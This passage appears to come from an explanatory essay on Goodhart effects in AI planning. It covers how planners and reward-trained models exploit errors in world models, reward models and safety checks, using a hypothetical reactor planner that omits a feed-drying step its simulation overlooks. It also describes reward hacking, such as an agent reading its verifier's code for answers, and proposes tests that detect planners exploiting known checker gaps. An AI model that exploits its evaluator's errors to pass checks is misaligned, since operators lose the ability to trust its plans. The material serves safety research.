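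Independent normal errors would only have slowed the improvement, but the plans on Wall got worse. The errors there depend on the plan, since a model that predicts every movement at half its true size is further off for large actions than for small ones.

Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range of the training data to see how much of the failure came from actions outside that range.

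| Task | Solved problems lost | Solved problems lost with limited actions |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 7% | 1% |

The failures on TwoRoom and some of those on Wall therefore look extremal. But the limit also lowered overall success on TwoRoom from 77 to 70 percent. On Cube, only 3 percent of the actions were out of range to begin with, and the failures came from sequences of individually ordinary actions.

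Demski and Garrabrant relate the regressional effect to interpolation (estimating between known points) and the extremal effect to extrapolation beyond them. For a sequence of 25 actions, it is hard to tell whether the model is interpolating or extrapolating, so the Cube failures could be regressional or extremal. None of them looks causal, because the model mispredicts how far an action moves the agent and would mispredict a recorded movement in the same way.

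A clearer extremal case comes from Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*. One of their planners carries out the single candidate plan with the best predicted score, whereas the cross-entropy method averages the best 30. They made each candidate repeat its actions five times, so that it could move a long way in one direction. On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, success fell from 52 to 34 out of 96 attempts.

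In the 24 attempts that Yin and colleagues examined closely, 35.4 percent of movements left the range of the training data, and the typical real cost was four times the predicted cost. With the same repeated actions, the cross-entropy method left that range in only 0.7 percent of movements, and its predicted and real costs nearly agreed. The method averages 30 good candidates, which keeps its plan away from the extremes that a single best-scoring candidate can reach.

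### Reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already tried to sort such failures into the four effects. They studied language models, using a reward model instead of a human to score the answers. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human to label the training data for smaller proxy models. They then selected answers by the proxy score and tracked the gold score.

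The gold score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of *n* answers, it followed

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*), where *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. The gold score, which is zero for a random answer, peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because *d* grows slowly with *n*, the decline takes many more answers than the rise. If the peak came at 100 answers, the score would return to zero at about 5 million under the formula. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data from at most 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

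They argue that a regressional effect with independent normal noise can't produce a peak, but accounts for part of the initial gap between the proxy score and the gold score. They attribute most of the decline to extremal effects, as the selected answers move away from the reward model's training data. In their experiments, a causal effect would look much like a regressional one. They didn't expect adversarial effects, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose.

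A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimization for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. This suggests that a better planner is no more dangerous for a given amount of blind selection. But Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs pass fixed tests more often, so operators shouldn't rely on that suggestion.

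Later work has found other patterns besides a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. The pattern also depends on the selection rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a rise and then a fall with ordinary best-of-*n* selection, but steady improvement after adding a penalty for answers unfamiliar to the reward model.

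### Does a better planner exploit the model more?

Before the results on Wall, the cross-entropy method had a reputation for coping well with model errors. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared it with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one plan in the direction that most quickly reduces its predicted distance from the goal. The difference between a plan's real and predicted distance kept growing under gradient descent but stayed near zero under the cross-entropy method.

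They made this comparison on the PointMaze maze task, where Tian and colleagues also found that the cross-entropy method lost no problems. The method's good record may therefore be due more to the maze than to the method. Gradient descent is also a blind search, because the gradient describes how the prediction changes, not how far it is from the truth. It can go badly wrong while following a single plan.

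Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the model. To correct errors that the planner finds, they first ran its plans in the real simulator and added the outcomes to the training data. This didn't reduce the difference, and success on two of three tasks stayed the same. They then trained the model on small disturbances chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible, which raised the success of gradient descent from 68 to 98 percent on PointMaze and from 80 to 96 percent on Wall. They attribute this to a smoother predicted cost, with fewer of the false low points where gradient descent gets stuck.

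More effective search can also help. Yin and colleagues noticed that the standard cross-entropy planner draws the five actions in each of the model's steps independently, so the actions partly cancel and the agent doesn't move far. They instead drew one action per step and used it all five times. With the same models, cost functions and number of sequences, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 runs over three tasks. At least 55 percent of the original failures (38 percent at the cautious end of their estimate) were avoidable without changing the model.

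This is compatible with the decline on Wall. The standard setting for that task stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to get worse, and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. In this setting, Tian and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method reached 88 percent on Wall without repair and 89 percent with the round-trip check. Planning again can correct a missed goal, but it can't undo irreversible damage such as a burst reactor.

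### When a model puts two policies in the wrong order

Experiments cover only particular models, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether any imperfect model could avoid the problem. It defines a model as exploitable if some policy A is better than another policy B in reality but worse according to the model. A planner that relies on the model would prefer B to A.

Such reversals are almost unavoidable when policies can vary continuously, for example through small changes to the probability of each action. If the direction of change that improves a policy's real value fastest differs from the direction that improves its predicted value fastest, some small step makes the policy better in reality but worse in the model. The model then ranks the policies before and after that step in the wrong order. The paper proves that the two directions can agree throughout a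 region only if the model ranks all policies correctly, or if all policies have the same value in reality or in the model.

The result also holds when the planner chooses only among nearly optimal policies, so removing bad policies doesn't help. For a finite list of plans, reversals may or may not occur, and the paper found no general condition that rules them out.

The theorem says only that a reversed pair exists. It doesn't say that a planner will find the pair or that the difference matters, and a reversal worth a thousandth of a bar counts as much as one that bursts the vessel. The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε and ignores reversals unless both the real difference and the predicted one exceed it. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, over all states and actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal exceeds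 the tolerance as long as the planner looks ahead no more than

*H* = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

steps. (With a discount factor γ, the number of steps counts as 1/(1 − γ).) For a tolerance of one step's full reward, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with errors of at most 1 percent is then safe for 11 steps, and one with errors of at most 0.01 percent for 101. A hundred times the accuracy buys roughly ten times the horizon.

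The proof limits how far the predicted value of any policy can be from its real value. A reversal larger than ε on both sides needs errors that add up to more than 2ε, so it can't occur if no single error exceeds ε. The amount of search doesn't appear anywhere, because the limit covers every policy a planner could find. The price is that δ is a worst case. If the reactor simulation leaves out the side reaction with water, δ could be close to 1 because of damp feed alone, and the safe horizon would be barely two steps, however accurate the simulation is on dry days. (A later section covers checks that require a plan to be safe under many possible models.)

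Even a model without reversals can cause errors in a safety check, because the check needs accurate values as well as the correct order. A simulation that predicts every peak pressure 0.5 bar too low ranks all schedules correctly, but a check based on it would pass a schedule that reaches 10.4 bar.

### From reaching a goal to passing a safety check

The models in Tian and colleagues' experiments score how close a plan comes to a goal. They don't screen plans for safety, and a plan that ends on the wrong side of a wall has only missed its target. (Their paper calls such plans adversarial, by analogy with images that fool a classifier, but whether the planner counts as an adversary is a matter for the next section.)

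The difference could make exploitation weaker or stronger. The cross-entropy method on Wall keeps lowering the predicted cost for as long as it runs. A planner for the reactor gains nothing from lowering a predicted pressure that already passes, so its search selects less directly for the model's errors. But searching for higher output can still lead it to conditions where the simulation is wrong, as in the feed example.

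The self-driving car planner in *SAFER* ranks maneuvers by their predicted return minus a penalty for predicted collision risk. The penalty is capped, so a large enough return could outweigh it, whereas a pass-or-fail check would reject a maneuver that was too risky, whatever its return.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a setting closer to plan-checking. A language model writes *N* answers, a learned filter rejects those it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. They prove that the probability of picking an unsafe answer approaches 1 as *N* grows if, at the highest scores, unsafe answers that pass the filter are sufficiently more common than safe ones. This can happen even if the filter's average error is arbitrarily small, because reducing the error only increases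 the number of answers needed.

Wachi and colleagues' experiments with language models separate two reasons why unsafe answers might win more often as *N* grows. A larger batch is more likely to contain a false pass, and a false pass may also be more likely to outscore every safe answer in the batch. The increase came mainly from the second effect, so an operator who only counts false passes would underestimate the risk. They assume that answers are drawn independently, which excludes planners like the cross-entropy method that sample each round near the best candidates from the previous round.

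## What an adversarial effect requires, and whether a planner that only searches meets the conditions

Tian and colleagues compare their failing plans to images that fool a classifier. A person who makes such an image knows what the original photo shows and keeps the changes too small to affect that, so if the classifier's answer changes, the new answer must be wrong. When the predicted cost falls, the cross-entropy method has no way to distinguish a better plan from an error in the model's prediction. Whether the method counts as an adversary depends on what an adversarial effect requires.

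### An agent with another goal

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the adversarial effect starts with an incentive. Someone optimizes a proxy in the hope of reaching a goal, while another agent has a different goal that competes for the same resources. If the other agent knows about the proxy, it gains by making high values of the proxy coincide with its own goal instead of the original one.

An earlier version of the post, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, gives the example of a company that rewards a programmer for writing many lines of code. The programmer would rather slack off, so he writes a script to generate lines that do nothing. Line counts can still fairly measure work elsewhere in the company. He only has to break the link between line count and work at the highest line counts, because those are the ones the company rewards.

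Manheim and Garrabrant describe an adversarial effect as an agent causing one of the other Goodhart effects. The agent can push the system into an extreme region, make a regressional error worse, or intervene on a cause.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" divides adversarial effects into two families. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent makes its own selection, knowing that the regulator will later select by the metric. In *cobra effects*, the regulator gives the agent an incentive to raise the metric.

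*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a real case of the first kind. Some electricity markets use a known optimization procedure to set production and prices. A company that owns power plants or lines can time its maintenance so that the procedure sets prices in its favor. Enron did this legally, and could plan it because it knew how the market would respond.

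### Campbell's law

Campbell's law, from social science, says that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant model it with two equations:

regulator's metric = regulator's goal + *X*

agent's metric = agent's goal × *X*

Here *X* is the error in the regulator's metric. In the reactor example, suppose the planner, whose goal is high output, lists schedules and the operators pick the one with the highest predicted safety, which equals real safety plus *X*. Across possible schedules, real safety, output and *X* are independent and standard normal, so a positive value is above average. The planner lists a schedule only if output × *X* is positive, so every listed schedule has either above-average output and overestimated safety or below-average output and underestimated safety.

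Neither selection favors output by itself. Half of the listed schedules are unproductive, and the operators choose by a score that has nothing to do with output. But a schedule with a high score usually has a positive *X*, and every listed schedule with a positive *X* is productive. If the list contains *N* schedules, the probability that the operators pick one with above-average output is

*N*/(*N* + 1)

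This is 91 percent for ten schedules and 99 percent for a hundred, compared with 50 percent if the planner doesn't filter the list. (Manheim and Garrabrant say that the agent's goal and its metric have zero correlation over all states. With a normal *X*, this requires *X* to average zero. If the simulation tends to overrate safety, the correlation is positive from the start.)

The chosen schedule is no less safe than before, because output and safety are independent in this example. The operators would lose safety if the two conflicted, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* assumes. They would also lose some safety if the planner listed only schedules where the product is large, since these tend to have large errors.

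To filter the list this way, the planner has to know whether the simulation overrates or underrates each schedule. But it could steer the operators just as well without that knowledge, by listing only schedules whose output and score are both above average or both below. The highest-scoring schedule on a long list would then almost certainly be productive. So an agent that only wants to influence a choice needs to know how the regulator chooses, but not where the metric is wrong. Knowing the errors becomes useful when the agent wants something that would fail an accurate check.

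Manheim's 2018 paper comes closer to requiring that knowledge. It says that the opponent's model of its victim lets it "intentionally select for cases where the victim's model performs poorly", or cases that promote its own goal. In one of the paper's models, the opponent knows how noisy the victim's measurement is in each case, but not which direction the error goes. Even this limited knowledge can do considerable damage. In the earlier example, the simulation's errors were four times as large for unusual schedules as for routine ones. If the operators choose the best-scoring of 100 routine schedules, its true value averages 2.2. If the planner gives them 100 unusual schedules instead, the average drops to 1.1.

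### Cobra effects

The name comes from a story about colonial India, which may not be true. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people responded by breeding cobras and killing them for the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's goal:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

In a *normal* cobra effect, such as breeding cobras, the agent changes a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked or assumed was constant. At the plant, a planner rewarded for low predicted pressure might tamper with the temperature readings that the simulation starts from.

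In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent only selects among the available options, but the incentive makes it select for the metric and therefore for the metric's errors, even if it knows nothing about them. Suppose the planner picks the schedule with the highest sum of output and predicted safety from 10,000 candidates. If output, real safety and error are again independent and standard normal, the chosen schedule averages about 2.2 on each. Its predicted safety is therefore about 2.2 too high on average, compared with 2.7 for a planner that selects by predicted safety alone.

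The result is much worse if the two goals are exactly opposed, so that output equals real safety with the sign reversed. The planner's new goal is then

−safety + (safety + *X*) = *X*

The planner therefore selects only for the error. The best of 10,000 candidates has an error of about 3.9 but is no safer than average. However, the planner can measure output exactly, and output here reveals the real safety, so it can find the error by comparing output with the score. A planner can therefore have information about a check's errors without studying the check, if it knows enough about its goal and that goal conflicts with safety.

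### Four conditions

These definitions suggest four conditions for deliberately exploiting a check: a goal other than safety, a need to pass the check to achieve that goal, information about the check's errors, and control over the features that the check gets wrong. The planner that skips the drying step meets all four. Its goal is output, the plant will run its plan only if the plan passes, it has the information that the simulation leaves out water, and it controls whether the schedule includes drying.

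The table applies the conditions to six planners. All of them can leave out the drying step.

| Planner | Goal other than safety | Stake in the verdict | Information about the errors | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampler | No | No | No | False passes at the base rate |
| Imitator of past plans | No | No | No | False passes as often as in the past plans |
| Policy trained on pass signals | Depends on the training | Through training | Unclear | More false passes if they earn more |
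| Misaligned but ignorant planner | Yes | Yes | No | False passes that become more likely with more search |
| Misaligned and knowing planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | A false pass at the first attempt |
| Knowing planner that reports errors | No | Yes | Yes | The engineers correct the simulation |

The random sampler has no goal, so its false passes are accidents. The imitator is similar, but its archive might include plans from a misaligned and knowing planner. If that planner wrote a tenth of the archive and always skipped the drying step, the imitator will skip it about a tenth of the time. It then repeats an adversary's choices without the adversary's goal or knowledge.

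The misaligned but ignorant planner resembles the planner in an earlier section that picked the most productive schedule that passed. It fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial misalignment because its goal differs from the operators' and it knows that its plan has to pass. But it cannot choose a false pass on purpose, so the operators can still reduce the risk by limiting the candidate plans it considers. The definition therefore covers planners that need different remedies.

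A planner has no reason to prefer plans that the check misjudges unless its goal depends on passing the check. Suppose a planner is rewarded only for the output its schedules would produce, whether or not the plant runs them. It will still skip the drying step, because that saves four hours, and the check will miss the problem. But it will also propose running the vessel at 12 bar, which the check will catch. If its reward also depended on passing the check, it would still skip the drying step but would not propose 12 bar.

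As with the gas alarm, engineers who know about a gap can take away the planner's control over it, here by always drying the feed. The most dangerous gaps are therefore the ones only the planner knows about.

The planner that knows about errors and reports them is not an adversary, so knowledge alone doesn't make a planner adversarial. If it included the drying step in its own schedules without reporting the error, those schedules would be safe, but the next planner could still exploit the gap.

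### A policy trained on pass signals

The trained policy is harder to classify. Suppose that after each round, training multiplies the probability of every plan by the reward it earned. Rejected plans earn nothing, and false passes earn 10 percent more than safe plans because they yield more. If the policy starts with one false pass for every 99,000 safe plans that pass, false passes will outnumber safe plans after 121 rounds. If all passing plans earned the same reward, the ratio would never change.

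By the end of training, the policy habitually skips the drying step, even though nothing in the training process contained the fact that the simulation ignores water. The next section considers whether such a habit counts as representing the checker's errors. The policy's stake is also indirect, because the reward has shaped the policy but isn't necessarily its goal.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses a similar case, in which a helper model trains or supervises a main AI system. The paper expects the main system to be more likely to exploit the helper if it has an incentive, for example because the helper supplies its training signal, or if it has gained situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. Exploitation is less likely when the main system pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. By this account,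 either incentive or awareness raises the risk, so training a planner on the check's verdicts can be dangerous even before the planner understands anything about the check.

### Does blind search count?

Some researchers think the distinction between an adversary and a strong optimizer matters little. *Optimization Amplifies* says that its warning about small errors applies to any optimization, not only the adversarial kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for a similar idea. The reference entry *Goodhart's Curse* says that a powerful agent that "neutrally" optimizes a proxy "will implicitly seek out upward divergences" of the proxy from the true values.

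The word "implicitly" matters because a blind search selects plans only for their scores. It does end up with plans that the model overrates, as the cross-entropy method did on Wall, but it would select an equally high-scoring plan with no error just as readily. The search controls the plan and has something like a stake in the score. It isn't an adversary under the four conditions, because it has no information about the errors and no goal beyond the score.

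A search can also contain adversaries. Suppose the operators ask several capable AIs for schedules and a simple program picks the one with the best score. The program only compares scores, but an AI that wrote one of the schedules may have designed it to exploit the scoring. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of a search for a plan to reach Mars. If the search uses a complicated goal, an adversary within it might suggest building a superintelligence that gets the traveler to Mars but also kills him.

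The post tentatively suggests choosing a very simple proxy, such as reaching Mars as fast as possible, and optimizing it extremely hard. A plan with a hidden purpose would probably take longer and lose to a plan without one, so more search would reduce the adversarial effect. But it would increase the extremal effect, since the fastest trip may involve acceleration that no human can survive, and the post says that this is not a good plan. For the reactor, selecting the lowest predicted pressure would similarly leave an adversary little room to pursue a hidden purpose, but could easily lead to conditions that the simulation predicts badly.

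### Planners that want a good grade

A capable planner might learn where the model is wrong, which a blind search can't do. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) considers AI designs in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" evaluates them. Turner argues that if the designers make the actor care only about high grades, it will be "positively searching for adversarial inputs", because a plan that fools the grader serves it as well as one that works.

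He illustrates this with two imaginary children. One has been taught to care about working hard, and the other about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. At first, both do their homework. As the second child gets smarter, he learns what else influences his mother's judgment and starts to exploit it. More search alone would not have led him to do this. His desire for a good evaluation gives him a different goal and a stake in her verdict, and his growing understanding gives him the information he needs.

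Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. He therefore recommends giving up on designs that rely on such a grader and building agents that value the real outcome. Such an agent might consider a few plans, estimate how good they are and choose one, without having a high estimate as its goal.

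An agent like this can still make mistakes. The commenter tailcalled suggested that the child who values hard work might read about neurosurgery, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent, and die. Turner agreed that the child would have overrated the plan, but replied that the child wasn't looking for plans he would overrate.

Charles Foster, another commenter, made a related point about agents that compare every possible plan. Such an agent considers what would happen if it carried out a particular plan, but not what would happen if it chose plans by this method. If it considered the method too, it would foresee that the method would find a plan that exploits errors in its own evaluation, and would choose a different method. The agent only has to know that its evaluation has errors somewhere, so even this vague knowledge helps protect a planner that wants what the operators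 want.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wasn't satisfied with the advice to avoid such designs. If planning turns out to make AI more effective, and people can't be persuaded to leave it out, researchers will have to find a way to use it safely. He also thought Turner's argument mixed up two kinds of grader. One is part of the physical world, where an AI's actions can interfere with it. The other evaluates plans before anyone carries them out. A plan can fool the second kind too, but Christiano saw no connection between that and either taking dangerous actions or how open-ended the task is.

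Turner answered that he had meant only the second kind. He added that open-ended tasks are harder to grade because more can happen and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. For the reactor, the check exists to reject dangerous plans, so any plan that wrongly passes is dangerous by definition.

Wei Dai argued that an AI that searches all plans for the highest score might defeat an otherwise equal AI that doesn't, so safety researchers would prefer a solution that keeps full search. Turner thought full search would be a handicap, because the AI would have to spend effort protecting its evaluation against the bad plans its search turned up. It would be better off not considering most of them.

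Dai replied that the AI would still be maximizing over the plans it did consider. He argued that people search far fewer plans than an advanced AI would, yet they fall for scams and invent harmful ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. He added that charitable funders receive proposals from applicants who may want to mislead them. The funders respond by making their evaluations harder to fool, and nobody considers charitable funding doomed. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought, but said that someone designing a system from scratch shouldn't fill it with applicants who want to fool the funder.

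Rohin Shah disagreed with Turner for another reason. He argued that any capable AI carries out plans that some process has selected strongly, and that this selection can go wrong whether it aims at a grade or at values the designers tried to instill. The child who is supposed to value hard work might instead value difficult challenges, enroll in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. Considering only two or three plans doesn't guarantee safety either, because the plans come from a generator that training has already shaped, so they aren't random. Turner called this argument vague and said that an agent with slightly imperfect values could still do fine, whereas an agent that optimizes a grade would fail badly.

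Shah's argument means that a planner that submits a single schedule may still have had a great deal of search behind it, all of it during training. Turner advises building a planner whose goal is to run the plant safely, so that the check would only have to catch honest mistakes. That would remove the adversarial effect, but plan-checking was originally appealing because the operators wouldn't have to trust the planner. If they can't verify its goals, they can't assume that it isn't trying to fool the check.

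### Siren worlds

In 2014, Stuart Armstrong described a thought experiment that begins with an adversary and then removes it. An evil superintelligent AI designs future worlds, and the steps leading to each, for people to inspect. If people approve a world, it comes into existence. The AI must answer honestly, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to present. It designs a *siren world*, which looks irresistibly attractive under inspection but contains as much hidden suffering as possible. The inspectors' criteria are far simpler than a whole world, which leaves plenty of room to hide the suffering.

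If such a design is possible, it is among the possible worlds even if no evil AI ever writes it down, so a search through all possible worlds for the one inspectors like best could find it without any malice. Siren worlds may be rarer than good worlds, because they need everything that makes a world terrible plus the means of concealing it. But Armstrong also expected the search to find *marketing worlds*, which have features that make them look as good as possible to inspectors, often at the expense of being good, but no hidden evil. For example, people in a marketing world might spend all day announcing how happy they are, which people in a truly happy world wouldn't do.

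A reactor schedule without the drying step needs no concealment at all, because the simulation already overlooks the danger.

Armstrong's remedies limit the search. One is to pick at random among the worlds that people judge acceptable. Another is to compare only a thousand random worlds, though this would probably miss the good ones too, and he guessed that finding them would take at least a trillion. He also suggested considering only the worlds that 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions could produce, which gives about 33 million. This works only if none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that optimizes for the inspectors' approval, because that one option would reintroduce the adversary.

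The limit depends on how common the traps are. If one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, a random search through 10^102 worlds should find about a hundred acceptable ones, with a 1 in 10^18 chance of including a trap. As with the reactor schedules, the limit matters mainly when the searcher takes the top-rated world.

### Is learning enough?

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that a powerful learning system puts adversarial pressure on its designers' assumptions even if it has no wish to harm anyone. The designers rely on these assumptions for safety and train the system to find out what is true. If an assumption is false, a system that learns better than they do may discover this or one of its consequences. The designers would then be better off with a weaker system. In the post's view, this is enough to make the situation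 adversarial.

One of its examples is a tabletop role-playing game whose organizer has planned epic battles. The players discover that, under his rules, bread, garlic and a basic healing potion combine into an explosive that kills every enemy, including the final boss. They have learned his rules better than he has, but they have nothing against him.

The reactor's check assumes that water in the feed doesn't matter. A planner that learns enough chemistry will realize that water does matter, even if nobody has told it how the simulation works. If it also learns that the simulation leaves out this effect, it has the information it needs to exploit the gap. Better learning can therefore satisfy the information condition without anyone intending it.

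However, it doesn't supply the other conditions. A commenter on the post objected that an intelligent system might see that an assumption will fail and do nothing about it, or even tell people, and that a false assumption can cause harm in a system that understands nothing, such as an aircraft's controls. The post's argument is stronger for a planner that already has a different goal, because every improvement in its understanding makes it more dangerous. If a planner recognizes errors and reports them, its operators would want it to learn more.

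### Is the category too broad?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" covers too much. The other effects have statistical definitions, while this one depends on the presence of an agent, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. The commentary ends up mostly accepting this mix of definitions, but still suggests dividing the adversarial category by how an incentive goes wrong.

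An incentive can give the highest reward to the wrong outcome, or reward the right final outcome but push in the wrong direction along the way. In one example, an agent was learning to cross a room, and leaving the room ended the attempt without a penalty. Penalties inside the room were common and rewards rare, so the agent learned to leave at once. A separate group of cases involves corrupted information, as when executives inflate their company's reported earnings to get a bonus.

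Manheim agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He replied that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures that result from misaligned goals or poor coordination.

Recent work uses the word even more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a language model that human feedback has trained to be agreeable, so it goes along with ambiguous requests instead of pushing back, and describes the training signal as the adversary. It uses the same label for an agent that reads its verifier's source code to extract the expected answers. Hiding the source code would stop that agent but wouldn't affect the agreeable model, which learned its habit from the feedback alone.

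## What it means to represent the checker's errors, what it adds to search, and whether current AI models do it

Two planners can submit the same reactor schedule, with the drying step left out, for different reasons. One earned more reward in training whenever it skipped the step, and the other has worked out that the simulation ignores water. If the engineers add the missing reaction to the simulation, the check will start rejecting the first planner's schedules, but the second planner can look for something else the simulation leaves out. How much a better simulation protects the operators therefore depends on which planner they have.

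### Four grades of information

A planner with no information about the check produces false passes only at the base rate. The simplest case is a random sampler that submits its first draw.

A planner with *scores only*, such as the cross-entropy method, receives the predicted pressure, the verdict or the gradient for each plan it tries. It can't determine how much of a score is error.

A planner with *habits* repeats what worked in training. It skips the drying step because schedules without that step scored higher in training, and it has no separate belief about how the simulation handles damp feed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a policy that researchers at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. The policy won 97 percent of its games and took less than 14 percent as much computing power to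 train as KataGo. Training only had to reinforce moves that beat KataGo, so the policy didn't need a description of what KataGo gets wrong.

A planner that makes an *explicit comparison* predicts both what a plan would really do and what result the checking model will give, then uses the difference. For a schedule with damp feed, it might expect a real peak of 11 bar and a simulated peak of 9.4 bar. It can do this for a schedule that nobody has tried, whereas a habit can develop only from something the planner did in training.

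Only explicit comparison fully counts as representing the checker's errors. A habit is a borderline case. It holds information about the errors, because the planner would have learned a different habit if the simulation had been wrong about something else. But the planner can't apply that information to a different kind of plan or report the errors to the engineers.

### A test that moves the errors

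Engineers could tell these planners apart by introducing errors into a simulation. They start with their best simulation, which stands in for the real plant, and make two faulty copies. Copy A leaves out the side reaction with water, so it wrongly passes schedules that skip the drying step. Copy B includes that reaction but leaves out the deposits that build up on the cooling coils, so it wrongly passes schedules that skip cleaning the coils. The engineers describe one copy to the planner, show it no scores, and record the first schedule it submits. They repeat this a few hundred times with each copy, using the same computing power every time.

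If only one passing plan in 99,000 is unsafe by chance, as in the counted example, even a single false pass among 200 first schedules would be surprising. But a high rate of false passes doesn't prove that the planner is using information about the check. It may just tend to produce short schedules. The engineers therefore have to move the error and see whether the schedules change. Suppose the planner skips drying in 60 of 200 schedules when it faces copy A. If it also does so in 58 of 200 with copy B, the skipping comes from a general tendency. If the number falls to 4 and many schedules now skip the coil cleaning instead, the planner is using information about the check.

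| What the planner has | False passes at the first attempt | When the errors move |
|---|---|---|
| No information | At the base rate | Same plans |
| Scores only | At the base rate, before it sees a score | Different plans, but only after a new search |
| Habits | More than chance, through gaps it used in training | Same plans until someone retrains it |
| Explicit comparison | More than chance, if it wants to exploit the errors | Different plans as soon as it learns about the new copy |

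The limit on computing power matters because a planner with a working copy of the simulation could compare a million schedules privately and submit only the winner. That would look like a false pass at the first attempt, even though the planner found it by ordinary blind search. This is harder to do if the planner has a written description of the simulation instead of a program it can run.

The test would not detect a planner that knows about the gap but wants a safe plant, since it would dry the feed and clean the coils with either copy. The engineers can ask that planner where the simulation is wrong. The test also covers only planted errors, so it can show that a planner would use a gap it has read about, but not whether the planner has already found a real one that the engineers don't know about.

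### How much information a choice needs

A result from statistics puts a number on what such information can do. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, study analysts who search a dataset for an interesting result and then report it. The reported figure tends to be too high for the same reason that the best-scoring plan does. They prove that, whatever procedure the analyst follows, the average error of the chosen item is at most

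σ × √(2*I*)

For normal errors, σ is their standard deviation. *I* is the mutual information between the choice and the errors, which measures how strongly the choice depends on them. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The bound also holds for other errors whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

If the choice doesn't depend on the errors, *I* is zero and the chosen plan's error averages zero, however long the search. For example, if the cost of raw materials is unrelated to the simulation's errors, a planner could pick the schedule with the cheapest materials out of a million, and the simulation wouldn't overrate it on average. Russo and Zou give a similar example from biology. Researchers often keep only the markers that vary most between samples and then report their averages. With normally distributed data, this filter introduces no bias, because a marker's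 measured variance is independent of the error in its measured average.

At the other extreme, a planner picks the plan with the largest error out of *n*. The choice carries log *n* nats of information, and the bound is σ√(2 log *n*). For 10,000 plans, the bound is 4.3σ, while the largest error actually averages 3.9σ. The bound gets closer to the true average as *n* grows.

A planner's choice can carry information about the checker's errors even if the planner doesn't represent those errors. When true values and errors have the same spread, a blind search that picks the best of 10,000 scores ends up with an average error of 2.7σ. According to the bound, its choice must carry at least 5.3 bits about the errors. That information comes from the scores, which contain the errors, and the search can't separate it from information about the true values.

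This gives the operators one way to limit a blind search. Russo and Zou show that randomness in the selection lowers *I*. For a quantilizer that picks at random from the top fraction *f*, the average error is at most σ√(2 log(1/*f*)). For the top 1 percent, that is 3.0σ, however many plans the planner ranks. In one of their simulations, picking results at random, with higher chances for higher scores, greatly reduced the bias. This method found strong real effects about as reliably as picking the top scores did, but it was less accurate when the effects were moderate.

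Adding randomness to the scores would do little against a planner that has already learned from another source that the simulation ignores water. The proposed test therefore withholds the scores. If the planner's first plans still depend on where the errors are, the information must have come from its training, the description or its own knowledge of chemistry. The information in the bound is about which of the possible places the errors are in, so engineers have to move the errors to measure it.

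A similar argument gives the information a planner needs to find a false pass when the check is pass-or-fail. If each plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a false pass, a planner that picks one every time needs at least 16.6 bits, which the sentence "the simulation ignores water" can supply. Less than a tenth of a bit on average could be enough to raise the chance of picking a false pass a thousandfold, to 1 in 100.

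### What knowing the errors adds to search

The additive model can be used to estimate how much blind search it would take to match a planner that knows every error. In this model, a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error. Suppose both are normal with a standard deviation of σ. A planner that picks the plan with the largest error out of *n* then gets an average error of about σ√(2 log *n*).

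A blind planner that takes the best score out of *N* plans gets a score of about √2 × σ√(2 log *N*), because scores have a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Half of that score is error on average, which comes to σ√(log *N*). The two errors are equal when

log *N* = 2 log *n*, or *N* = *n*²

By this formula, knowing all the errors of 1,000 plans is equivalent to searching blindly through a million. The approximation is too high at realistic search sizes, and the exact number is about 250,000.

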